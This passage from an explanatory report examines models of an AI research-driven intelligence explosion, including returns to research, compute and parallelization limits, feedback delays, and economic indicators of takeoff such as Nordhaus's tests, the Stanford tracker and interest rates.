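The estimates also have biases in both directions. Overstating growth in research effort lowers the estimated r, while understating that growth raises it.

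Leaving out computing power biases r upwards, because researchers had far more of it for experiments every year, as well as more colleagues. Counting only OpenAI's staff gives an r of 1.1/0.85, or 1.29, instead of 0.96.

Companies benefit from research spillovers, such as ideas from universities and, for language models, from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. Including academic staff and computing would lower the measured growth of effort, so leaving them out probably makes estimates from company data too low.

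The number of papers published can be a poor proxy for research effort. If it grows faster than the amount of useful research, the estimate of r will be too low. If companies stop publishing their best work, the count will miss some of the growth in effort and the estimate will be too high.

Ho and Whitfill use a single average for output, which assumes that software has improved at a constant rate. The arrival of reasoning models may have sped up that improvement. If it did, the average misses the recent acceleration and makes their estimate of r too low.

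Computing power affects the forecast as well as the estimate, because in a software explosion the number of AI researchers soars but the supply of chips for experiments does not. The simplest assumption is that research effort depends on labour and computing with fixed weights. In that case, r has to be multiplied by labour's weight, which is about a third. This lowers the language model estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 and moves every other estimate further below one. If no other input can replace experiments, there is no explosion at any value of r.

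The severity of this limit depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Ho and Whitfill describe earlier work by Whitfill and Wu, which found that researchers and computing power substitute easily for each other if small experiments are informative, but are strong complements if experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues call this evidence mixed. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. This would provide better evidence about r than another regression on old papers.

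### Efficiency and capability

All these models represent software quality as a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore splits progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do. It rises when an AI writes the same code at a tenth of the cost, or better code at the same cost. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. It rises when an AI starts to choose which experiments to run, which only people could do before.

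A software explosion needs both AI capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little computing power for the tasks it can do, but people still do the rest, and their pace limits progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. The explosion can happen without full automation, as long as the share of work left to people shrinks quickly.

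Tadepalli estimates returns for efficiency, r_E, by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff. The main evidence on efficiency is the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a fixed test score, which has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. Combining this with three estimates based on training lowers the figure to about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous rates, efficiency growth is 0.92 and staff growth is 0.86, so r_E is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

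Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes successfully 50% of the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and software accounts for about 46% of that growth. Tadepalli infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. With an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, r_C is 3.45.

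That apparently comfortable margin relies on 96 test tasks to represent AI research. r_C falls to 1.4 at the low end of Tadepalli's range for how the horizon translates into automated work, and to about 1.4 if tasks cannot replace one another at all. Under both assumptions, it is 0.5, and people remain the bottleneck.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both ratios exceeded one in 49% of them. Only the efficiency ratio was too low in 37%, only the capability ratio in 7%, and both in the other 7%. The 49% depends on how the ranges were chosen, and the model leaves out computing for experiments and training, so the figure is not the probability of an explosion. With r_E at 1.07, even a small penalty for scarce computing would push it below one.

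The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

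### When, and how fast

If r is above one and stays there, progress accelerates. The date depends on more than r. Software quality follows the same hyperbola as output did in the section on accelerating curves, with λ − β in place of B. Progress is ten times as fast as at the start when a tenth of the time to the singularity remains, which happens after

0.9 / ((λ − β) × g₀)

where g₀ is the starting growth rate. Li and colleagues start from software that doubles every 4.5 months. The table applies that pace to several values of r and λ.

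| r | Years until progress is ten times as fast, λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 15 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 1.26 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.39 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1.89 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Chan and colleagues estimate that after about 1.5 years, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Their central estimate of λ is 1.40, which would mean doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They explain that there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, though the ratio of the two, r, may still be about right. Forecasters can therefore trust an estimate of r more than a date calculated from λ and β.

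With Chan and colleagues' central values, each doubling of software quality takes about three-quarters as long as the one before, so progress accelerates smoothly. The acceleration ends within two years, mainly because software already improves quickly.

Progress also arrives in separate discoveries of unpredictable size. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with random improvements and kept r at 1.39. If each discovery improves software by 1%, the singularity comes 15.5 to 17.9 months after the start in 90% of cases. If each is a tenfold improvement, that range widens to 7 to 57 months. Nobody knows the typical size of a discovery, and Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. In their model, the uncertainty remains the same proportion of the time left as the singularity approaches.

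The model can also include a fixed delay before each improvement reaches the AI researchers. Any delay, however short, removes the singularity. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the total number of doublings eventually grows by about 39% every three months. This is still far faster than exponential growth, but output stays finite. Training runs, which can take three months or more, are a likely source of delay.

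All this assumes that r stays above one. Ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and there are limits to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimate a chance of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year before it ends.

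GDP also depends on how quickly firms adopt the AI and workers change tasks, so none of these dates is a forecast of GDP. In the previous section's example of AI that makes 30% of tasks almost free, output rises by about 66% if the elasticity is 0.3. If that change takes twenty years instead of one, growth is about 2.6% a year instead of 66%.

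## Carrying a model beyond the range in which it was tested

The previous section's dates depend on a research equation that economists have tested only on growth of a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion could bring double-digit rates or higher. Erdil and Besiroglu have the same worry about models of the whole economy, which is one reason they put the odds of explosive growth close to even.

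A relation can fit every past observation and still fail later, because variables that used to move together may stop doing so. Suppose the number of AI researchers and the supply of chips both double every year, while software quality doubles 1.4 times a year. Each doubling of researchers might produce all 1.4 doublings of quality, or it might produce 0.4 while each doubling of chips produces the other 1.0. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. If AI then multiplies the number of researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed, progress accelerates under the first explanation, where returns to research (r) are 1.4, but fades under the second, where they are 0.4.

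Real estimates of r may have this problem, since computing power grew very fast in the years they cover. Chan and colleagues add that some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If the supply of chips had been fixed, the same research effort might therefore have achieved less.

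### When people change their behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to compare policies. The equations in these models summarised how people had behaved under earlier policies. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes their behaviour and therefore the equations that describe it. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

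The standard example is the Phillips curve, which links low unemployment to fast rises in wages and prices. Suppose that inflation equals expected inflation plus half the gap between 6% and the unemployment rate. While people expect stable prices, unemployment of 4% goes with inflation of 1%, year after year. A government that sees this record might decide to hold unemployment at 4% and accept the 1%. But the curve fitted to that record is accurate only while expectations don't change. Once people come to expect 1%, inflation rises to 2%, and if they always expect last year's rate, it reaches 5% in the fifth year.

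Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, looked for such shifts in annual figures for Britain from 1857 to 1987 and the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found a large one in 1914, when countries abandoned the classical gold standard, and another in the late 1960s, during the breakdown of the Bretton Woods system, which had tied currencies to gold through the dollar.

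Economic relations don't always shift as soon as policy changes, though. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, changed its policy to bring inflation down. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but substantial evidence of an effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. A forecaster should expect some parameters to change much sooner than others.

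The saving rate used in models of AI and growth may not hold if AI speeds up growth. If AI workers cost $15,000 each, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula makes growth 1.5 times the saving rate, so a rate of 20%, which comes from slow-growing economies, gives growth of 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think saving could rise, because AI may make investment more productive and shift wealth to people who save a lot. At 40%, a rate some East Asian countries have reached, growth would be 60%, or 30% if machines and chips wore out by 30% a year. But people who expect to be several times richer in ten years have less reason to save now. If the saving rate fell to 10%, growth would be 15% even with no wear.

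### When the formula decides the answer

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University examines a different weakness. Most models of self-improving AI make the speed of progress a power of the current level. Under this formula, growth can't be superexponential without leading to a singularity.

Let A be the level of capability and f(A) the speed at which it rises. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by f(A). Adding up the times for all gains from the present level A₀ to infinity gives

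time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the doubling times add up to a finite sum, the model has a singularity. For f(A) = kA^(1+ε), the sum is finite whenever ε is above zero, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. For f(A) = kA × log(A), the growth rate is proportional to the number of doublings so far, so the tenth doubling takes about a tenth as long as the first and the hundredth about a hundredth. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so capability stays finite at every date, although it eventually exceeds every exponential.

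These two kinds of growth can be almost impossible to tell apart in past data. If an economy starts out growing at 2% a year, each tenfold rise in output doubles the growth rate under the power law and adds 2 percentage points to it under the logarithmic rule.

| Output, as a multiple of the start | Growth rate, power law | Growth rate, logarithmic rule | Year reached, power law | Year reached, logarithmic rule |
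|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 2.8% | 3% | 49 | 47 |
| 10 | 4% | 4% | 83 | 80 |
| 100 | 8% | 6% | 125 | 126 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 8% | 145 | 160 |
| 1 million | 128% | 14% | 164 | 224 |
| Infinite | Infinite | – | 166 | Never |

The power law and the logarithmic rule give growth rates that differ by at most 0.17 percentage points until output has risen tenfold. If growth swings by about 1.5 points from year to year, the average growth rate alone is uncertain by about that much after eighty years of data. A forecaster with only those eighty years could not choose between the two rules. Yet growth takes 50 years to rise from 5% to 20% under the power law and 160 years under the logarithmic rule.

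Ord suggests that the logarithmic rule could arise if each AI researcher benefits slightly from the others' work. If each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, A, then total progress is proportional to A × log(A). The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same formula. But few formulas give growth that is faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. Raising the logarithm to any power above one produces a singularity, and a little duplication of work could slow growth to exponential or below.

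More generally, no measurement over a limited range can show whether growth has a singularity, because that depends on f(A) at levels nobody has reached. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, which looks like the start of a hyperbola. If the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure reaches about 80 million times its starting level after two years but never becomes infinite. Ord still counts accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion.

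The choice of formula also changes estimates made from real data. As described in the previous section, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reached two opposite answers about whether researchers can replace computing power, and the choice of formula is the reason.

### When there are more researchers than anyone has managed

Doubling everything a factory uses at least doubles its output, because the owner can build a second factory. Research may not scale this way, since two teams may make the same discovery, and the duplicate adds almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results.

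The research equation allows for some duplication through the exponent λ, but it sets no limit on speed. If λ is 0.5, going a hundred times faster takes ten thousand times as many researchers, but under the equation a large enough team could still finish a century's work in an afternoon. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks this is implausible. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

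More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but some steps in each experiment have to wait for earlier ones. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that help with this, such as simulators that let engineers test many designs at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The tools available at any moment limit how many researchers can do useful work.

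*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment in which AI agents ran into this problem. Three AI workers tried to improve the same piece of software in parallel. An AI adviser proposed a different task for each, but in one condition the experimenters withheld these assignments. In one round of that condition, all three workers added code for the same feature, and none improved the score. Later, two submitted files that were identical except for one label. When workers received their assignments, they could build on earlier improvements. The experiment shows that better coordination can raise the ceiling, but with one programming task and three runs per condition, it can't show where the ceiling lies for a million agents.

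What happens after full automation depends, in Trammell's account, on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds.
- If it rises faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than the number of researchers, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting an endless acceleration.

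In a simple version of these cases, each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers but raises the number who can usefully work at once by only p doublings. In the previous section's equation, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. With the ceiling, it accelerates only if p × λ is greater than β, so an r above one is no longer enough on its own. The value of p must also exceed 1/r, which is about 0.72 for Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39, and nobody has measured p.

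Trammell thinks that research was short of researchers for most of history and the ceiling seldom mattered, which is why past data contain so little information about it. Chan and colleagues note that the number of American researchers grew a hundredfold over seven decades, which left plenty of time to build universities, journals and better instruments. An automated workforce could grow that much in months or years.

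Trammell still expects automated research to bring a technological explosion. AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the ceiling may rise sharply when they take over research. Each one may also become more intelligent, which helps without adding more researchers. But copies of one model tend to think alike, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr.

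He proposes an experiment to measure the ceiling. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. The fixed period matters because in ordinary historical data, extra researchers arrive as the easy ideas run out, and the two effects are hard to separate. If adding agents beyond a thousand no longer increases progress, the ceiling for that problem is about a thousand. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the ceiling can rise.

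### When feedback takes time

In most growth equations, each improvement speeds up the next one instantly. In reality, a person or AI system first has to build the improvement and put it to work. Ord calls the time needed to complete the feedback loop once the "generation time". It could be seconds for an AI agent that rewrites the software around it, months for a better training method, and decades for a new way of printing chips.

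Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described a feedback loop in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need that long to make new chips. By the end of the fourth year, the AI researchers have completed five doublings, so computers are 32 times as fast. After that, speed rises 16-fold every year, which is exponential growth without a singularity.

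Ord proves more generally that a feedback loop made of separate steps produces a singularity only if infinitely many steps fit into a finite time and capability grows without limit over those steps. Larger gains per step therefore can't produce a singularity if the steps stop getting shorter. Since the time per step probably cannot shrink to zero, he regards superexponential growth without a singularity as the normal case. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate for a while, settle into much faster exponential growth and finally level off. Until it levels off, that path resembles the switch from one of Hanson's growth modes to another.

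The previous section mentioned that any fixed delay also removes the singularity. Li and colleagues prove this by putting the delay into the research equation. If a new AI system takes D months to deploy, today's AI researchers run on the software of D months ago:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × A(t−D)^λ

Here c is a constant, A(t) is software quality now and A(t−D) is its quality D months ago. Writing B for A^β turns this into

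dB/dt = C × B(t−D)^r

where C is another constant. The proof that B never becomes infinite is short:

1. With D at three months, the right-hand side during the first three months depends only on values from before the start, which are all finite.
2. B therefore rises at a finite speed and is still finite when the three months end.
3. The same argument covers the next three months, and every three months after that.

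The argument works for any r. In the long run, the logarithm of software quality is multiplied by r every D months. With r at 1.39 and a three-month delay, it doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth has settled into this pattern, software that has improved a thousandfold since the start will have improved a millionfold 6.4 months later, and a trillionfold 6.4 months after that.

The delay makes more difference early on. Suppose software has been doubling every 4.5 months when AI takes over all the research, and λ and β have Chan and colleagues' central values. Without a delay, software quality becomes infinite after just under 17 months. With a three-month delay, it is nearly 50 times its starting level at that point.

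Li and colleagues warn that the theorem depends on where the delay occurs. The theorem does not cover a model with a second feedback channel that works instantly.

### How to read an infinite prediction

A model that predicts infinite output must be wrong somewhere, but it may still describe the period in which it was tested. Steady growth of 2% a year is accepted as a description of the past century, though it also gives impossible results if extended far enough. An economy that grew at that rate for ten thousand years would multiply its output by about 10^86, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

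Ord suggests reading a singularity as physicists often do, as a sign that the model must stop applying before the singularity's date and something it leaves out takes over. He doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches a singularity within six years should be read the same way. When judging a forecast, it helps to ask how far the equation has to hold for the forecaster's conclusion to be true.

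The hyperbola from the section on accelerating curves, with B at 0.55 and growth restarted from 3% in 2019, reaches infinity around 2080. Growth passes 30% about six years earlier, when output is 66 times its 2019 level, so a prediction of explosive growth needs the curve to hold up to that level of output. People can investigate whether energy, land and minerals would allow that. A forecast that relied on the final six years would be much weaker, because the curve has output rising from 66 times its 2019 level to infinity in that time.

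Ord lists several things that could stop an AI explosion well below any ideal intelligence, including a shortage of training data and the limits of silicon chips or neural networks. A model that predicts a singularity is refuted if the predicted date passes uneventfully, as von Foerster's did last month.

Some quantities can become infinite without anything impossible happening. If an AI system completes 90% of its tasks correctly, it fails once every 10 tasks on average. At 99% it fails once in 100, at 99.9% once in 1,000, and at 100% the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. The infinity comes from measuring reliability by the number of tasks between failures instead of the success rate. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, as Ord points out. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but it could still lack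 creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

AI could be dangerous even without a singularity. If it made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the world would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### Steady growth is an extrapolation too

The trend of about 2% a year, which a forecaster who distrusts all this may fall back on, comes from an economy in which investment could build more machines but not more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that semi-endogenous growth models with this constraint explain the modern record fairly well. In those models, long-run output growth can't greatly exceed population growth. They therefore predict that the fastest sustained growth should be around 3% a year and that output should have stopped accelerating when population growth slowed in the twentieth century, and both predictions match the record.

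In the textbook model, the predicted growth rate depends on that condition. If capital's exponent is a third, output eventually grows at the growth rate of the workforce plus 1.5 times the growth rate of technology. When both grow at 1% a year, output grows at 2.5%. If AI systems can do people's jobs, and firms add them so quickly that the effective workforce grows by 20% a year, the same equation gives output growth of 21.5%, with technology still improving by 1%.

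Extending the 2% trend through the arrival of such systems assumes that labour will stay hard to expand. That may be right, since AI might keep replacing parts of jobs, as earlier technologies did. Erdil and Besiroglu also accept that other bottlenecks may already be holding growth down or may appear soon after AI can replace workers. But growth during a century without machines that could replace most workers is weak evidence about growth in an economy that has them.

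### Checks a forecaster can run

Before trusting a model outside the range in which it was tested, a forecaster can compare each input's highest level and fastest growth in the data with those in the forecast. If the forecast depends on a thousandfold increase in researchers within two years, that increase has no precedent in the data, however well the model fits the past.

Another check is to fit the model to data from before a known change of regime and then predict what followed. Hanson did this when he fitted his growth modes to data up to 1900. The typical error in such a test shows the uncertainty of a new forecast better than the error within the fitted period does.

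It also helps to change the doubtful assumptions one at a time. The table does this for Chan and colleagues' central case, in which λ is 1.40, β is 1.01 and software at first doubles every 4.5 months. (They get about 17 months for the first row because they count 4.5 months as the length of the first full doubling.)

| Change to the model | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| None | 15 months |
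| Each doubling of software quality raises the number of useful researchers by 0.9 doublings | 23 months |
| The same, with 0.8 doublings | 53 months |
| A three-month deployment delay | 36 months |
| A logarithmic rule with the same initial acceleration | 38 months |

Progress still becomes ten times as fast in every row, but the date changes. If the useful number of researchers rose by 0.7 doublings, progress would slow down instead. The forecaster should therefore report the date of a finite milestone, such as a tenfold speed-up or 30% growth, under each version. The date of the singularity is less useful, since only some versions have one.

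Some of the missing numbers could be obtained. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

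## Reading current data for signs of takeoff

If AI is going to transform the economy, some statistics should change before world output starts doubling every year. Economists have used growth models to work out which ones, and have looked for those changes in recent data, mostly from the United States.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus devised the best-known set of tests. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he concluded that no singularity was near. He defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, which doesn't require infinite output. His 2017 draft of the paper explains the tests and applies them to data up to about 2015.

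In his model, firms combine labour with information capital (computers and software), which improves by a constant percentage each year. Growth accelerates only if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one. In that case, firms rely more and more on information capital, which they can use to make more information capital.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth passed 20% when capital's share of income reached about 80%, and it exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose faster and faster, although labour's share of income shrank towards zero.

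| Sign to look for | Why it should appear | Nordhaus's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Otherwise labour holds growth back | Ambiguous: estimates are close to one |
| Faster productivity growth | Acceleration has to show up here eventually | Negative: total factor productivity (TFP) growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Rising capital share of income | Machines do more of the work | Positive: up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
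| Capital–output ratio that rises ever faster | Capital, adjusted for quality, grows faster than output | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | It improves faster than other capital | Positive, although the share of computers had recently fallen |
| Productivity growth that official statistics miss | Unrecorded improvements in computers should raise measured productivity in the industries that use them | Negative: no broad sign of this |

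Even the two positive results implied that takeoff was many decades away. Capital's share of income was about 40%, and rising at 0.47 points a year, it would take 85 years to reach 80%. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock.

The capital share moves slowly in Nordhaus's model, which lends some support to a straight-line projection, although that is an odd way to date an acceleration. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to quality-adjusted capital per worker, raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. Raising capital's share from 40% to 80% multiplies that ratio by six. With an elasticity of 1.25, capital per worker has to rise about 7,800-fold, which takes 94 years at 10% a year. With an elasticity of 2, it has to rise only 36-fold, which takes 38 years. The date therefore depends heavily on the elasticity,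 and Nordhaus found the evidence from the elasticity test ambiguous.

### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of regularly updated AI indicators. Its Takeoff Tracker, described in *Tracking the economic singularity*, follows twelve series and compares each with its own history every month.

The lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and the information capital share. It dropped the other three:

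- Timely and consistent estimates of the elasticity of substitution are hard to produce and interpret.
- The capital–output ratio could move either way. Some kinds of capital may pile up before automation raises output much, but once machines do most of the work, each machine should produce more, and the ratio would fall.
- Nobody regularly publishes estimates of the productivity growth that official statistics miss. The lab plans to add this test later, using its GDP-B measure of free and new goods.

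It replaced them with output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and the network-adjusted capital share. This last measure is the part of a product's price that goes to owners of capital anywhere in its supply chain. Suppose a phone costs $100. The manufacturer pays $30 to workers, keeps $30 for its owners and spends $40 on parts, and the parts supplier splits its $40 equally between workers and owners. Owners receive $50 in total, so the network-adjusted capital share is 50%. At 100%, machines would make the phone and everything that goes into it without human labour.

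By mid-2026, the readings were as follows:

| Evidence for takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and R&D as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild | Information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity; ten-year real interest rate; network-adjusted capital share in electronics, and the highest in any sector; growth in energy consumption |
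| Contradictory | None |

The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Whether the strong readings are evidence at all depends on the statistical rule behind them:

1. The lab fits a straight-line trend to each indicator up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for deviations that last several periods.
2. It simulates many possible paths after 2019. In these, the trend stopped in 2010 and the indicator has fluctuated around its 2010 level ever since.
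3. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated ones. A reading at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, one from the 80th to the 95th is mild, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory. Everything else is neutral.

By design, the second step counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Suppose a share has risen by half a percentage point a year since 1997, with random deviations of about one point. By 2026 it is 8 points above its 2010 level, far beyond the 95th percentile. It was already 5 points above in 2020, so it would have counted as strong evidence two years before ChatGPT came out.

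The lab describes both series with strong readings as continuing their historical upward trends. Nordhaus's model predicts such trends in the decades before a singularity, so they are some evidence of takeoff, but they would also be expected if nothing had changed. Suppose a strong reading has a 90% chance of appearing if takeoff is near and an 80% chance if it isn't. A forecaster who starts with a 10% probability of takeoff should then move to about 11%. A faster rise than before 2019 would be much better evidence, though it could also have another cause. Nordhaus notes that housing and measurement errors may explain much of the rise in the capital share.

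The mild readings are weak evidence too. By construction, a series that has only fluctuated around its 2010 level has a 20% chance of a reading of mild or stronger. If the ten indicators without a strong reading were independent, three or more of them would reach mild by chance about a third of the time. The share of information-processing equipment has only returned to its level of the early 2000s, which no takeoff followed.

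### Interest rates and expected growth

Output data describe the past, whereas bond prices reflect what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

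R = ρ + g/θ

Here R is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting expected inflation), g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ measures people's impatience. θ measures how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of human extinction also raises the rate, because people save less when they may not live to spend the money.

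The formula treats growth as certain. Uncertainty makes the signal much weaker. Suppose consumption will grow by 1% a year for twenty years, after which it will either continue at 1% for another ten or jump to 30%. With the same impatience and θ, a bond that pays one unit of consumption in 30 years is worth

e^(−0.3) × [(1 − p) × e^(−0.3) + p × e^(−3.2)]

where p is the probability of the jump. The price implies the following interest rates:

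| Probability of explosive growth after 20 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A safe bond is worth most in futures where people stay comparatively poor, so those futures have the most influence on its price. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but investors could still give it a 10% chance, since that would raise rates by only a third of a percentage point.

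Actual rates have been low. The ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and according to the Stanford tracker, the mid-2026 rate is elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues suggested that rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low either because transformative AI is unlikely in that time or because markets are badly underestimating it.

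Their paper also tests whether expected growth affects interest rates, using surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries and, where they exist, inflation-linked bonds. When expected growth was one percentage point higher, real rates were typically about half a point higher. But expected growth never explained more than 27% of the variation in rates, and usually 10% or less. Other factors, such as ageing populations, also affect rates.

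There are several objections to using interest rates this way. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth is not one thing, which makes its link to interest rates less clear. Chow and colleagues accept that people who are already rich might have no reason to save less, because new goods could keep extra spending as valuable to them as ever. People would also have no reason to save less if they cared only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's.

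It is also hard to profit from correcting the market. Winnings from a bet on explosive growth would arrive when the investor is already rich and needs them less, and an investor who bet on extinction would not live to spend them. Unless many millions of people change how much they save, interest rates can stay low even if a few investors foresee takeoff.

Interest rates can also rise for other reasons. The economist Lael Brainard argued in a December 2025 presentation that AI companies' demand for capital raises financing costs and crowds out investment elsewhere (Brainard 2025). Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that compete for wealth because it will determine their share of AI labour. Well before any breakthrough, this competition pushes the model's one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% otherwise.

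The most direct test is *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), which examined US government bonds around the dates of 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, the opposite of what the Ramsey rule suggests. They fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

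Under a simple version of the standard model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations that allow expected growth to rise. For instance, AI may shift wealth towards people who save a lot, or make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. Their data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

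Investors seem to react to AI progress, but the direction of their reaction is hard to interpret. A small rise or fall in long-term real interest rates is weak evidence about takeoff. A rise of several percentage points would deserve attention if borrowing by governments and AI companies could not explain it.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. They also note that the companies that build transformative AI may not be listed or may not keep the profits.

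### Building data centres versus using AI

An AI boom can raise GDP before AI does any useful work, because data centres count as investment when companies build them. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63% of American GDP a year, more than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications.

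AI's effect on American output has been small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the AI buildout. He found that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the accompanying stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and encourages them to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman cautions that this is only one model.

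Imports explain most of the gap between the spending and its effect on GDP. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million but GDP by only $30 million. The chips still count towards gross world product (GWP), since some country made them. The economy was also near full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates and reduced investment in areas such as housing.

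Data-centre construction adds to growth only while it is increasing. Suppose spending on data centres rises from 1% to 2% of GDP in one year, and 70% of it goes on imports. This raises growth that year by 0.3 percentage points, but if spending stays at 2% the next year, it adds nothing to growth. A takeoff needs a gain that continues after construction levels off, and that has to come from the work AI does.

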